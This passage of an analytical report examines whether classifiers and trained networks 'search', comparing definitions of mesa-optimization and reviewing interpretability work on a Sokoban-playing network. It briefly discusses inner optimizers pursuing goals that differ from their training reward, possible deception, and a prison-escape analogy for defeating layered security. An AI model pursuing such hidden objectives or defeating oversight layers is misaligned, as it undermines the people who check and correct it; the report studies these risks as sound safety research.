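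The case for calling this search is strong. The network builds candidate plans from parts, predicts where each would lead and compares them under an objective that is separate from the plans. If someone moves the goal, the network returns a different plan without retraining. Neither Hubinger and colleagues nor Taufeeque and colleagues mention iteration in their definitions.

Running the simulators one after another would also make no difference to the result. Unlike the parallel network, a program with a single simulator would repeat a routine, looping through the 64 plans in order, but it would produce the same predictions, scores and choice. If only the loop counts as search, an engineer can stop a system from searching by adding enough hardware to run all the simulations at once.

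Requiring that scores guide what a system examines next gives even stranger results. A simple chess program might examine every sequence of three moves, whatever the scores turn out to be. Alpha-beta pruning, a standard shortcut, uses the scores found so far to skip sequences that can't affect the outcome, so the program finds an equally good move in less time. Under this requirement, the simple program isn't searching until a programmer adds the shortcut. The guest-list program doesn't count as searching either, because it checks its lists in a fixed order and uses the results only to decide when to stop. Neither does the traveller who compares driving with taking the train.

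The case against the 64-plan network is that it needs four times as many simulators for each additional move, must examine every plan to find a good one, and can't spend longer on a harder problem. Someone who values search for coping with new and difficult situations might reasonably see the network as a very limited example of it.

Another argument against it is that the network resembles a classifier with 64 classes, since the list of plans never changes and each plan has its own output. If the simulators and the evaluator were simple enough, an engineer could reduce them to 64 rows of weights, as in the TreeQN example. But until someone does that, the network differs from a classifier that stores 64 plans because it works out where each plan leads.

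The case for counting the network as search is stronger. A search that takes a lot of computation is inefficient, but it is still a search, and a chess program that always stops after three moves is limited in the same way. The network differs from a classifier in how it evaluates plans, so search doesn't require iteration.

### A fixed number of steps

Someone might still insist that search must be able to continue for as long as a problem requires. *Searching for Search* points out that a transformer's forward pass has a hard limit on the number of sequential steps, because information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. If search has to be open-ended, no feedforward network searches in a single pass, and we can know this without examining its weights.

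A fixed number of layers isn't enough to rule out search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies a 15-layer version of Leela. Choosing each move in one forward pass, it won all five games against a human player rated above 2100. Researchers can't learn how it finds its moves by counting its layers. AlphaZero also has a fixed limit when it runs 400 simulations per move, and no one concludes that it isn't searching.

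If a bounded number of rounds is enough, a feedforward network could iterate a few times. If proposing candidates, scoring them and using the scores takes three layers, a 15-layer network has room for five rounds, and five rounds of binary search can find one option among 32. The network would have to learn the routine separately for each round because its layers don't share weights, and *Searching for Search* also raises this difficulty. Hudson argues that a network can only approximate an unbounded search with a series of heuristics, which makes the boundary between searching and following heuristics hard to draw.

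These networks are better suited to checking many candidates at once than to searching through many steps in sequence. A transformer applies the same weights at every position in its input, so it could in principle run one learned simulator on 64 plans in parallel. *Three questions about mesa-optimizers* gives an example of how large a network such a search might need. A short program takes a number n of up to 2³⁰ and tries every k below n^0.7 to find the one that leaves the largest remainder when k² is divided by n. For the largest n, that is about 2.1 million candidates. The post estimates that an equivalent network would need a number of connections proportional to the number of candidates. One reply calls feedforward networks "circuits, not programs" and says that a loop fits a recurrent network more naturally. But this loop tries the same values of k whatever the scores are, so a wide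 enough network could check them all at once.

We also can't tell from the number of layers how many of them a network uses for a given problem. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) measured how much each part of an eight-block network contributes to its score for a knight fork, a move that attacks two pieces at once. At higher playing strengths, the parts that mattered most were deeper in the network. In language models, Gupta and colleagues found that common words such as "the" reach the top of the ranking in earlier layers than nouns and verbs. But *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) describes other work concluding that deeper language models don't use their extra layers for more involved computation.

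The limit applies only to a single forward pass. A language model that writes a plan, lists the plan's faults and then writes a better one uses an evaluation to choose its next candidate, and it can continue for many thousands of tokens. It does this with the same weights it uses to pick a single token. Whether it can iterate without a fixed limit therefore depends on whether we take the system to be one forward pass or the whole process of writing.

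## Accepting that search comes in degrees, or replacing the definition

The repairs all depend on there being a condition that separates chess programs from classifiers. Several writers doubt that there is one. Some treat search as a matter of degree, so that a classifier can search a little. Others define it by the range of problems a system can solve or by how the system behaves, and some would stop asking whether a whole network searches.

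### From bottle caps to chess programs

Demski's contrast between selection and control leaves room for a scale. A selection process can try out and score any of its options, while a control process produces only one. *Selection vs Control* lists systems roughly from least to most agent-like. A bottle cap comes first, since it has no sensors and almost no moving parts. A thermostat senses the temperature and corrects it. A plant works like a very complicated thermostat, except that no single part of it seems to store a target. A guided missile may track where its target is, but it probably steers by formula instead of comparing routes. A chess program is a controller, because it has only one game to play, but it picks each move by comparing many. Demski thinks systems start to resemble agents somewhere before the chess program, so a definition restricted to selection may leave out systems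 that matter for safety.

Selection can also turn into control gradually. As scoring an option takes more resources, a system can score fewer options, and if scoring took infinite resources, the system would have to commit to one option without scoring any. Demski doesn't think this explains the whole difference between selection and control, because a thermostat with a perfect thermometer would still be a controller.

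In *Searching for Searching for Search*, Hudson suggests that we could see a thermostat as searching over two options, "up" and "down". If the target is 20 degrees and the room is at 17, "up" might score 3 and "down" −3. A real thermostat needs only the difference between the two temperatures, much like the two-class classifier that stores only the difference between its rows of weights. If search comes in degrees, neither system is a problem, since both can count as search to a small degree. Hudson adds that if finding search is important, then so is finding a control process that imitates it.

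*Clarifying mesa-optimization* applies this kind of thinking to language models. It claims that current transformers already do some mesa-optimization, that each generation from GPT-2 to GPT-4 did more than the last, and that there is no cut-off between networks that do it and networks that don't. It mainly compares networks to a chess grandmaster who has one second to move. She has no time for a proper tree search, so she relies on habits built up over years of longer thought. The post predicts that networks work similarly, using a messy stack of heuristics that borrow pieces from search algorithms.

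The comparison doesn't quite support the claim. According to the post, the grandmaster is not optimizing during that second, although her habits approximate the results of earlier optimization. If networks resemble her, they don't optimize at all in a forward pass, which is different from optimizing a little.

The post makes predictions that could prove it wrong. One is that a network trained on small knapsack problems, which involve choosing what to pack under a weight limit, will not rediscover the textbook algorithms. Another is that a language model will use different circuits for chess and Go, even though one search algorithm can play both. One reader disagreed with the knapsack prediction and expected a network with more layers than the weight limit to learn the standard method. The reply was that such a finding would change the view that search comes in degrees.

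### What the scale measures

To place a classifier on the scale, we need to know what the scale measures. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, by Ivan Vendrov, calls a process more "search-like" the more candidates it considers. But in the comments, Vendrov calls a program more search-like if it lists possible actions and evaluates their consequences, and less so if it maps inputs directly to actions. These two measures rank systems differently from each other and from the iteration criterion discussed in the previous section.

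| System | Candidates scored | Earlier scores guide later candidates | Predicts consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 2 at most | No | No |
| Person solving a hard problem | A few dozen | Yes | Yes |
| Planner that simulates 64 plans | 64 | No | Yes |
| Classifier with a thousand classes | 1,000 | No | No |
| A* on a realistic problem | Millions | Yes | Yes |

The figures for the person and for A* are Vendrov's rough estimates. He accepts the implication for people, calling their reasoning "not very search-like". But by the same count, a network that labels photographs is more search-like than a person working on a difficult problem, and an extreme multilabel classifier with 8.6 million labels is about as search-like as A*.

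Counting candidates can also make a more skilled system count as doing less search. A commenter on *Selection vs Control* describes a hot tub at 60°F that its owner wants at 102°F. No pattern of switching the heater on and off will beat leaving it on until the water is warm enough, so someone who understands the tub has nothing to try out. Vendrov agrees that an infinitely efficient search would be optimal control, because it would never consider an inferior action. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* similarly observes that chess players skip more of the search tree as they improve. It also predicts that more powerful networks will do more mesa-optimization, but if we count candidates, a network that improved as chess players do would be doing less.

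Vendrov hints at another measure when he discusses a network that takes five steps of gradient descent and then acts. He wouldn't call it very search-like, because most of the optimization came from whatever chose the starting point. Perhaps, then, we should measure how much comparing candidates contributes to a system's performance. For a classifier, this contribution has no clear value. Suppose a classifier has a thousand equally common classes. Its accuracy would fall to 0.1% if we replaced argmax with a random choice, and to about 0.1% if we kept argmax but fed the last layer random features. The comparison and the earlier layers therefore each seem to account for all of the classifier's accuracy above chance.

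*Clarifying mesa-optimization* ultimately focuses mostly on long-term planning. Its spectrum runs from language models that reason step by step in text, through models that also write plans in some form of memory, to a system that simulates large parts of the world and carries out whichever plan scores highest. (The post came out of a winter 2022 research programme, and models that keep notes as they work have since become common.) An image classifier doesn't plan, so it scores zero, as most people would want, but so does the guest-list program. The spectrum measures how far ahead a system plans, which is a graded version of the requirement for predicted consequences, and it has the same problem with puzzles.

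People could agree that a kettle was warmer than a bath long before anyone had a thermometer, and a defender of the gradual view could say that search can be ranked the same way. That is fair for clear cases, since everyone puts A* above a thermostat. But the measures in the table give conflicting answers about whether a classifier searches more than a person does, and the gradual view gives no reason to prefer one of them. One reader of the post was more interested in what kinds of cognitive work a network does, and towards what ends, than in how much mesa-optimization is happening.

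### Search as general problem solving

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected to Vendrov's definition in the comments on his post. Wentworth thinks a general search process takes a problem or objective from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it or scores well on it. The crudest way to do this is to list possible actions and evaluate each one, which he calls brute-force search. Gradient descent does better because it uses slopes to determine the next step. People working on hard problems spend most of their effort on subproblems, abstractions and analogies, and little on complete solutions. A person who examines only a few dozen possibilities therefore ranks low as a searcher by Vendrov's definition but high by Wentworth's.

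Vendrov replied that this seems to describe every optimization process, including Gauss-Jordan elimination, which compares no candidates. A commenter on *Selection vs Control* mentions an even simpler kind of optimizer, which differentiates a function and solves for the point where the slope is zero. For example, the lowest point of ax² + bx + c, when a is positive, is at

x = −b / 2a

This formula returns 2 for x² − 4x + 7 and −1 for 2x² + 4x + 1. It accepts infinitely many objectives and returns the best x for each, but it computes only one value of x each time.

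Another reader of Vendrov's post complained that Wentworth's definition covers even lookup tables, since a table that stores a plan for each of three goals takes in a goal and returns a plan. Wentworth answered that he excludes methods specific to a small number of problems. That excludes the table but not the formula, which handles infinitely many problems of one narrow kind. He could say that quadratics and linear equations are not a broad enough class, but then "broad" would need a unit of measurement, as "search-like" does.

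The choice of definition also affects how strong Vendrov's main argument is. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that training might favour search because a general method takes less space to write down than a separate answer for every case. Vendrov objects that human programmers think this way because their time costs more than the computer's. Training instead looks for the best network within a fixed limit on computation, such as 50 sequential steps of 100 million multiplications each. Comparing candidates uses some of that computation, which might do more good if used for better heuristics. This is a reasonable argument against expecting networks to try thousands of options, but it is much weaker against Wentworth's kind of search, because an efficient general method might fit within the limit.

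Whether an ordinary classifier meets Wentworth's definition seems to depend on what counts as a new problem. Its user gives it an image and not a goal, but the user of a chess program also gives it only a position, and the goal is always to win at chess. If each new position is a new problem, then so is each new image, and a classifier solves endless problems of the form "Which label fits this picture?" If only a new objective counts, then most chess programs don't do general search either. The tree search inside a chess program would work for other games if a programmer supplied other rules and another evaluator, but the last layer of a classifier would also work with other rows of weights.

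Whether changing those rows gives the classifier a new goal depends on how we describe the same arithmetic. In the three-class example, the image had the features (2, 1) and "dog" won with a logit of 2.5. If an engineer changes the dog weights from (0.5, 1.5) to (0, 0.5), the dog logit falls to 0.5 and "cat" wins with 2. We could say that she changed the classifier's criterion. But engineers who speed up output layers treat the features as a query and the rows as a collection of items to search through. On their description, the image supplied the criterion, which is twice the first number in a row plus the second, and the engineer replaced one of the candidates.

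A better reason to deny that new rows are a new goal is that a planner given a new goal still has to work out how to reach it. The user of the robot that simulates 64 plans only has to tell it where the goal now is. But someone who wants a classifier to recognise horses has to find a row of weights that picks out horses, and by finding it she has already done the difficult part. This seems to be what Wentworth's definition gets right, and it excludes ordinary classifiers regardless of how many candidates they compare.

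CLIP is harder to exclude because it computes the row from whatever description its user types. Wentworth can't exclude it by requiring search to return a plan, since he counts gradient descent as search, and gradient descent returns a list of numbers.

### Judging planning by its effects

Another option is to judge by behaviour and ignore the mechanism. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) studied agents trained by reward alone, without an explicit model of their environment. Under many definitions such an agent does not plan, because planning requires looking ahead with a model. Guez and colleagues ask whether a definition should exclude a deep network that has learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. They measured planning by three behavioural properties: the agent should cope with new situations drawn from an enormous range, learn from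 relatively little data, and do better when it has more time to think.

Guez and colleagues' network, called DRC, runs a stack of recurrent layers several times before each move. After a billion steps of training, they compared it on unseen Sokoban levels with other networks, some of which had a planning method built into their structure. Taufeeque and colleagues later studied a Sokoban network of the same design as DRC.

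| Network | Built-in planning structure | Levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| DRC | None | 99% |
| ResNet (feedforward) | None | 96% |
| CNN (feedforward) | None | 92% |
| I2A | Simulated futures | 84% |
| Plain recurrent network (LSTM) | None | 74% |
| ATreeC | Search tree | 57% |
| VIN | Dynamic programming | 56% |

DRC also did well on the other tests. When Guez and colleagues trained it on only 10,000 levels, it did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on the training levels, compared with 33.5 points for a smaller version. To test whether the agent could use extra thinking time, they made it do nothing for up to ten steps at the start of each level. It then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, while the plain recurrent network didn't improve.

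The table shows that a network's behaviour can be a poor guide to its structure. ATreeC solved far fewer levels than the feedforward networks, even though it is the companion design to TreeQN, which Hubinger and colleagues call an optimizer by design. The feedforward networks have no built-in search and score each move in a single pass, as a classifier scores its labels. If we judged planning by success on new levels, they would have a better claim to it than ATreeC.

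Checking whether extra thinking time helps seems a more promising way to exclude classifiers. A feedforward classifier gives the same answer every time it sees the same image, so extra time can't help it. But the planner that simulates 64 plans at once can't use extra time either, and there is a strong case that it is searching. The test might also admit some classifiers that run in a loop. For example, the cells that vote on a handwritten digit could well settle on the right label more often if they exchanged more messages.

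Hubinger and colleagues took the opposite position in the same year, defining an optimizer by the algorithm it runs. *Searching for Search* does the same. One of the 2019 paper's authors explained this choice in a comment on *Selection vs Control*. The author's intuition was that selectors are more coherent in unfamiliar conditions. Given a very different input, a selector will still pick something that scores well on its objective, whereas a controller may stop working. The author had "fairly low confidence" in this argument and would have preferred a distinction based purely on behaviour, because behaviour causes the damage, but the team hadn't managed to find one.

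A classifier is perfectly coherent in this sense, but that doesn't mean much, because it returns the label with the highest logit even when we show it television static. Such coherence should worry us only if the scores still track something meaningful on unfamiliar inputs, as they would for an agent that can find red objects in a maze it has never seen.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) give the main reply to the behavioural view in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They point out that planning-like behaviour might come from another mechanism, such as complex learned heuristics. They count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. Unlike older definitions, theirs doesn't require an explicit model of the environment, and the agent may predict consequences by any method.

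Their own DRC agent shows why a network's last layer isn't enough to determine whether it searches. After training, the agent always takes the action with the highest logit, so its final step is the same as a classifier's. If the agent plans and an image classifier doesn't, they must differ in how they compute their logits.

Bush and colleagues also measured how thinking time affected other versions of the agent. With five extra steps, a nine-layer version solved an additional 5.3% of medium levels, but a single-layer version gained only 0.8%. They treat both results as behavioural evidence of planning. Anyone using a purely behavioural definition would have to decide whether so small a gain is enough, which again means choosing a point on a scale.

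Researchers still use behavioural tests for language-model agents. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) looks at what an agent does after an error. Repeating the same call counts as model-free behaviour, while identifying the type of error and switching strategy counts as model-based, the kind in which an agent simulates consequences before it acts. But a program could pass this test without simulating anything, by using a classifier to sort error messages into five types and a table to look up a remedy for each. The test is a sensible measure of whether an agent recovers from errors, but we can't use it to determine whether the agent searched for the remedy.

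### Looking for component steps

Hudson tried to write a definition broad enough to cover every kind of search, and concluded that the result was "useless" because it gives researchers no guidance on what to look for in a network. A narrower definition might describe one particular algorithm, but a network could use some approximation that matches no algorithm a person would think of. *Searching for Searching for Search* therefore proposes looking for the smaller steps from which a search is built. It lists ten, and says that there may be more:

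- **Changing the set of options:** generating, eliminating, modifying, merging and splitting them.
- **Judging the options:** evaluating them with scores, or comparing them without scores.
- **Other steps:** thinking about the input differently, rearranging the options, and selecting some or one of them.

These steps are more precisely defined than search is, and finding one could help researchers find another. If they found where a network evaluates its options, for example, they could look nearby for whatever produces them. They could also watch the steps appear during training, and perhaps get a warning before the network combines them into a search. Even knowing which options a network considers would be useful if some of them involved deception.

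The triviality objection also applies to this proposal. Hudson writes that finding a step such as evaluating or modifying would be strong evidence of search. But an ordinary classifier both evaluates and selects by Hudson's definitions. Those two steps can't be strong evidence of search if networks that don't search also have them.

A little arithmetic shows how much the choice of step matters. Suppose we think that 10% of some group of networks search. If all the networks evaluate options, finding evaluation in one of them leaves the probability at 10%. Now suppose that 80% of the networks that search modify their options, while only 10% of the others do. If we find modification in a network, the probability that it searches becomes

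(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 0.47

These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But they suggest researchers should look for steps that classifiers rarely perform, such as modifying, merging or splitting candidates.

Even those steps may be hard to identify. Hudson notes that merging two options is equivalent to modifying one and eliminating the other, so two researchers could describe the same computation with different steps. The steps may also reveal little about a network's goals, because many forms of search don't require one consistent objective. Hudson wrote most of the post in 2022, but by the time it appeared in 2024 had come to see component steps only as a way to reduce the difficulties, and thought that looking for search in networks might not be worth the effort.

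### Search as a useful description

Some people conclude that there is no hidden fact about whether a network searches. The weights aren't labelled to show which part is the world model and which is the planner. Networks may range continuously from clear search to clear habit, and more than one description may fit any of them. On this view, calling a network a searcher is a choice of description, and a good one if it helps us predict what the network will do. The view resembles the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals.

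Towards the end, *Selection vs Control* considers a similar idea, that selection and control may be two kinds of analysis instead of two kinds of system. We can analyse a chess program from the outside, as a controller with one game to win, or from the inside, as a process that selects among moves. One of the 2019 paper's authors agreed in a comment and linked the two analyses to that paper's terms. The mesa-objective belongs to the view from the inside, and the behavioural objective to the view from the outside.

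On this view, the triviality objection is much weaker. We can describe a classifier as searching over labels, and the remaining question is whether the description helps. It helped engineers speed up output layers by leading them to methods for finding items in large collections. It doesn't help safety researchers or anyone else predict how the classifier will behave on strange images, because it only restates that the classifier picks the label with the highest logit.

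Safety researchers need to choose a description of an agent before they see the behaviour that matters. In mazes where every door is red, for example, "It goes to doors" and "It goes to red things" predict the agent's behaviour equally well.

People who see search as a description can partly answer this objection by counting predictions about interventions as well as behaviour. In the two-action example based on TreeQN, the networks with and without lookahead act alike, but describing the one with lookahead as a search lets us correctly predict how it will respond to new value weights. The description is useful because of how the network works inside, which is what defenders of a structural definition wanted to know about.

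## Where the views part

The table below applies five of the proposed conditions to seven systems. The verdicts are this report's own, and each disputed one comes with a reason. "Many" means more than a hundred candidates. "Tree search" means a program that skips unpromising lines of play, such as a chess engine with alpha-beta pruning. The row for analysis by synthesis covers the digit images that the program generates and compares with its input, because its ten labels are fixed, like any other classifier's.

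| System | Many candidates | Composed candidates | Shared evaluator | Predicted consequences | Scores steer later candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-class classifier | No | No | No | No | No |
| Language-model output layer | Yes | No | No | No | Disputed: only if successive tokens are one choice |
| Region-proposal detector | Yes | Disputed: it adjusts preset boxes | Yes | No | Disputed: scores only discard boxes |
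| Stored-value agent | No | No | No | Disputed: it predicts reward, not events | No |
| Analysis-by-synthesis classifier | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed: it predicts an image, not an event | Yes |
| 64-plan simulator | Disputed: only 64, but four times as many with each extra move | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tree search | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The three-class classifier fails all five conditions and tree search meets all five, so any one of them would separate these two systems. But a language model's output layer is also a plain classifier, and it may score 200,000 tokens, so requiring many candidates doesn't exclude classifiers in general. The other four conditions do, as long as each token counts as a separate choice. They also give some answers that seem wrong, and so do their combinations:

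| Requirement | Apparent searches it excludes | Doubtful cases it admits |
|---|---|---|
| Composed candidates | Robot choosing between two doors | Perhaps the detector |
| Shared evaluator | Robot with a separate simulator for each door | Detector, CLIP |
| Predicted consequences | Guest-list program | Mushroom program |
| Scores that steer | 64-plan simulator, guest-list program | Perhaps a language model writing a sentence |
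| Composed candidates and predicted consequences | Guest-list program, robot choosing between two doors | None clearly |
| Shared evaluator and predicted consequences | Guest-list program, robot with separate simulators | None clearly |
| All five | 64-plan simulator, guest-list program, traveller | None |

The definition works best when it requires predicted consequences together with either composed candidates or a shared evaluator. Both versions include the 64-plan simulator and tree search. They exclude the plain classifiers, the detector, and the mushroom program, whose table of penalties covers only two actions. They also exclude the stored-value agent, even if reward counts as a consequence. Their main drawback is that they exclude the guest-list program, because it predicts nothing.

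An either/or rule would include it again. Under this rule, a system searches if it predicts the consequences of its candidates, or if it composes several candidates and scores them with a shared evaluator. That includes the guest-list program, the traveller and the robot, and excludes plain classifiers and CLIP. Whether it includes the detector depends on whether shifting and stretching a preset box counts as composing. If it does, so does working out the next value of x in Newton's method, and the rule includes both. Otherwise it excludes both, even though Newton's method is a textbook way to optimize.

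But anyone can produce a rule like this by collecting judgments about cases and joining conditions until they fit those judgments. The rule doesn't explain why predicting consequences and combining parts belong to the same concept. Whether it needs to explain this depends on what kind of thing search is, how exact a definition has to be, and what the definition is for.

### Fact or description

Hubinger and colleagues treat search as a fact about the algorithm a system physically runs. By contrast, *Clarifying mesa-optimization* says that whether transformers "truly" do mesa-optimization is not a meaningful question, and instead asks whether they can do the kind that leads to harm.

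Filan tested the factual view by putting what he called "a little bit of a troll question" to Hubinger. He described a maze program with a variable called my_utility, which stands for the length of a path, and a function called my_maximizer. Because of a programming mistake, my_maximizer finds the minimum, so the program returns the shortest path. Filan asked what the program's objective is. Hubinger answered that it is the negative of what the variable names suggest, and that researchers who could see only the names would be badly misled. On his view, the question has a right answer, and finding it requires really understanding the implementation.

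Recent work on what it means to implement an algorithm makes the factual view harder to defend. To test whether a network implements an algorithm, researchers usually translate the network's activations into the algorithm's variables, then check that changing the activations has the same effect as changing the corresponding variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm passes this test for any network if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated. In its experiments on two tasks, the match was nearly perfect even for untrained networks, and the translations also worked on new data.

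*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects this kind of result to an old philosophical argument that almost any physical system implements almost any computation. Philosophers presumed that stricter requirements, such as causal ones, would block the argument. The same presumption underlies the earlier reply that the doubling machine doesn't search because nothing inside it holds the scores and causes the output. If any translation is allowed, someone might find activations in an ordinary network that pass for such scores.

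The factual view therefore needs a limit on which translations count. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* suggests allowing only linear ones (weighted sums) when there is reason to think the network stores the relevant features that way, and otherwise weighing a translation's accuracy against its complexity. A linear limit would rule out the far-fetched cases, but it would not answer the triviality objection, because a classifier's logits are already weighted sums of its features and so satisfy even this strictest limit.

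Someone who holds the factual view should have doubts if two equally simple translations, one treating a network as a tree search and the other treating the same network as a list of rules, both survived interventions. Someone who sees search as a description should have doubts if applying one fixed limit identified search in trained planners but never in untrained networks, and correctly predicted the effects of new interventions. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* gives the factual view some support, since it reports weights in the Sokoban network that encode how each action changes a position and can be read without an elaborate translation.

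### Conditions or resemblance

The attempts to repair the definition assume that search has necessary and sufficient conditions. Another approach is to start with clear cases and count as search whatever resembles them closely enough. *Searching for Search* takes Monte Carlo tree search and A* as clear cases, and natural selection and stochastic gradient descent as disputed ones. *Selection vs Control* presents its two categories as clusters without a formal boundary, and Demski says he isn't proposing "one true distinction". Similarly, when Filan asked whether he was a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger said that humans are mesa-optimizers "of a form", but "relatively non-central" ones.

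We use many ordinary words this way. On this view the plain classifier is an easy case, because it shares almost nothing with tree search. The cases in between are harder. In the first table, analysis by synthesis clearly meets four of the conditions that tree search meets, while the 64-plan simulator clearly meets three. A digit classifier that uses analysis by synthesis therefore resembles tree search more than a planner does. We could reverse the order by giving extra weight to predicted consequences, but the clear cases don't justify that, because they meet all five conditions.

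A commenter on *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* gives an example in which the choice of features matters a great deal. Alice, Bob and Carol are in prison. Alice thinks only about escape. Carol reads, works and makes friends, and would leave only if she came across an open door. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the remaining hour working on his escape. If the prison has five layers of security, each 90% reliable, Carol has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding all five open, whereas Bob, like Alice, will eventually arrange for all five to fail at once. A prison designer would therefore group Bob with Alice, even though he resembles Carol in most respects.

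The example suggests that resemblance can work, but only if we know why we are making the comparison. It also weakens Barnett's argument that people aren't mesa-optimizers because they usually consider three or four options and leave the rest to habit. Searching 4% of the time may be enough to make a system dangerous.

Someone who wants exact conditions could settle for resemblance if trained networks that predict consequences nearly always compose their candidates and share an evaluator too, since there would be few borderline cases to argue about. Someone content with resemblance should reconsider if people who accept the same clear cases keep disagreeing about the same network.

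In *Does it need to be either "pure search" or "no search"?*, a discussion under Vendrov's post, Vendrov and a commenter disagree about whether AlphaZero's policy network, the part that scores moves directly, performs search. The commenter says that it "definitely performs search" and is probably the clearest example among the systems of the time, while Vendrov expects that it doesn't. Both accept that AlphaZero's full tree search is search, and they soon suspect that they are using different definitions.

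### What the definition should predict

Vendrov adds that training taught the policy network to imitate the results of a search, so it might go wrong in unfamiliar positions in the same way a search would. He and the commenter could agree on this prediction and still disagree about the word. The prediction is the important part for safety, and the 2019 paper relies on such a prediction.

Hubinger and colleagues explain in a footnote that their worry is ultimately "optimization in the direction of some coherent but unsafe objective". An objective is coherent, roughly, if the system pursues the same thing across many situations, as the agent in the mazes does if it always heads for red objects. But they define an optimizer by whether it searches, not by whether its objective is coherent, so they have to assume that the two are linked. They consider this assumption reasonable but in need of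 further work, since search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a coherent objective.

There are reasons to doubt that a coherent objective requires search. Barnett's key-collecting network consistently goes after keys by following a simple rule. Filan also raised the possibility of a lookup table that stores everything a dangerous optimizer would do, which would presumably be just as dangerous. Hubinger replied that training is very unlikely to produce such a table, because it would need the right entries even for situations that never came up in training. If he is right, search may still be the usual way to get a coherent objective in complicated environments, even though it isn't required in principle.

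*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) provides some evidence about whether search is sufficient. In one experiment, researchers trained transformers to copy an optimizer that minimizes a quadratic function step by step. They then let each model continue from its own previous steps and measured two kinds of error. Bias is error in a consistent direction, which suggests that the model has the wrong objective. Variance is error that differs from run to run, which suggests that the model pursues its objective unreliably. Bias fell much faster than variance as models got larger, so greater size helped them learn the right objective more than it helped them pursue it reliably. A network that has learned something like a search may therefore still behave incoherently.

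The experiment is simple, and the paper's broader findings are in dispute. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) criticises the paper's main measure for language models, the share of a model's error that comes from variance. When a model's most common answer to a question is correct, the measure treats nearly all of its error as variance, so a model that answers correctly 99 times out of 100 is scored as almost completely incoherent on that question. This criticism concerns question answering and doesn't affect the quadratic experiment.

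The footnote makes it easier to see the problem with counting every classifier. Suppose we want the word "searches" to help predict how a network will behave when its situation or goal changes. An agent trained in mazes with red doors typically has one logit for each action and takes the action with the highest. It meets the generate-and-evaluate definition whether it plans its route or only follows a few rules about walls and colours. Hubinger wanted a structural definition to tell these two kinds of agent apart because, as he told Filan, "it's the generalization behavior that we care about". A definition that admits every classifier doesn't serve this purpose, even if it is correct as a use of the word.

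It also fails to provide the benefits that researchers hoped to get from looking for search. *Searching for Searching for Search* lists three. Researchers might learn the search's goal, they might be able to replace that goal while keeping the network's abilities, and they might take the absence of search as a sign that the network generalizes poorly and is less likely to deceive anyone. The argmax over a classifier's labels provides neither of the first two. The third is lost because every network with an ordinary output layer would count as searching.

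A fair defence of the broad definition is that broad words are often useful. "Vehicle" is useful even though it covers both bicycles and lorries and doesn't predict stopping distances. But safety researchers would then need a second, narrower term for the systems that worry them, and they would have to choose among the same conditions to define it.

For predicting behaviour, the best two criteria seem to be a shared evaluator and predicted consequences. A system that meets both can work out where an unfamiliar option leads and score the result, which gives some reason to expect it to stay competent in a new situation. These criteria exclude the guest-list program, but that is acceptable here because nobody needs to predict how it will act in the world. Meeting both criteria still doesn't guarantee that a system will adapt to a new goal, as the chess program with one-step lookahead showed.

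Some researchers think the argument for risk doesn't need the word "optimizer". In the discussion of *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, one of the 2019 paper's authors is happy to drop the claim that agents are well described as optimizers, but wants to keep the claim that a system's own goals can differ from the reward used to train it. Another participant agrees that the argument for risk doesn't depend on the definition, but warns that the solutions often do. For example, a plan to find a network's objective in its weights and check it won't work on a network that has no such objective, even if that network is dangerous.

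Researchers could compare networks that meet a strict definition of search with equally capable networks built from heuristics, to see whether the searching networks pursue wrong goals more consistently in new situations. If they do not, those who expect search to predict coherent goals would have to change their minds. If they do, people who are satisfied with the broad definition, or would drop the term, would have a practical reason to adopt a narrower one.

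## What experiments on trained networks have shown

Researchers have looked for planning inside networks that solve Sokoban puzzles, play chess or write text. For each experiment, we can ask whether a plain argmax classifier would pass the same test. An image classifier would fail many of them only because it outputs one label and stops, so it has no later moves to plan. A fairer comparison is the classifier described earlier that picks one of a thousand stored ten-move plans without ever working out where a plan leads. If that classifier would pass a test, passing it is not evidence of search.

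### The Sokoban network

The Sokoban levels in these experiments have a playable area of eight by eight squares, with four boxes and four targets. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In training, the network receives a reward of 10 for finishing a level and 1 for each box it puts on a target. It loses 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every move.

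The network is DRC, the recurrent design that Guez and colleagues introduced. Its memory is laid out like the level, with 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers. Each layer updates a square's numbers mainly from the numbers for that square and its neighbours. Before every move, all three layers run three times, and a small ordinary network then turns the memory into four logits, one for each direction. The memory carries over to the next move, so the network can continue computing a plan as it plays.

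### Reading and changing a plan

Taufeeque and colleagues define search as comparing several plans by their predicted outcomes, but set a lower standard for having a plan. They say a network causally represents a plan if a simple model can read the network's future actions from its activations, and if changing those activations changes the plan and the actions together. They trained probes on a version of DRC with 1.29 million parameters, then altered its activations to see whether its behaviour changed to match.

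| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Successful interventions, average | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction a box will move from each square | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction the agent will move from each square | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the agent will push next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target will receive a box next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

An F1 score, where 100 is perfect, combines the share of a probe's positive predictions that are right with the share of real cases it finds. The box probe predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happened. For the directions, the best case counts an intervention as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked, because interventions that would trap a box tended to fail.

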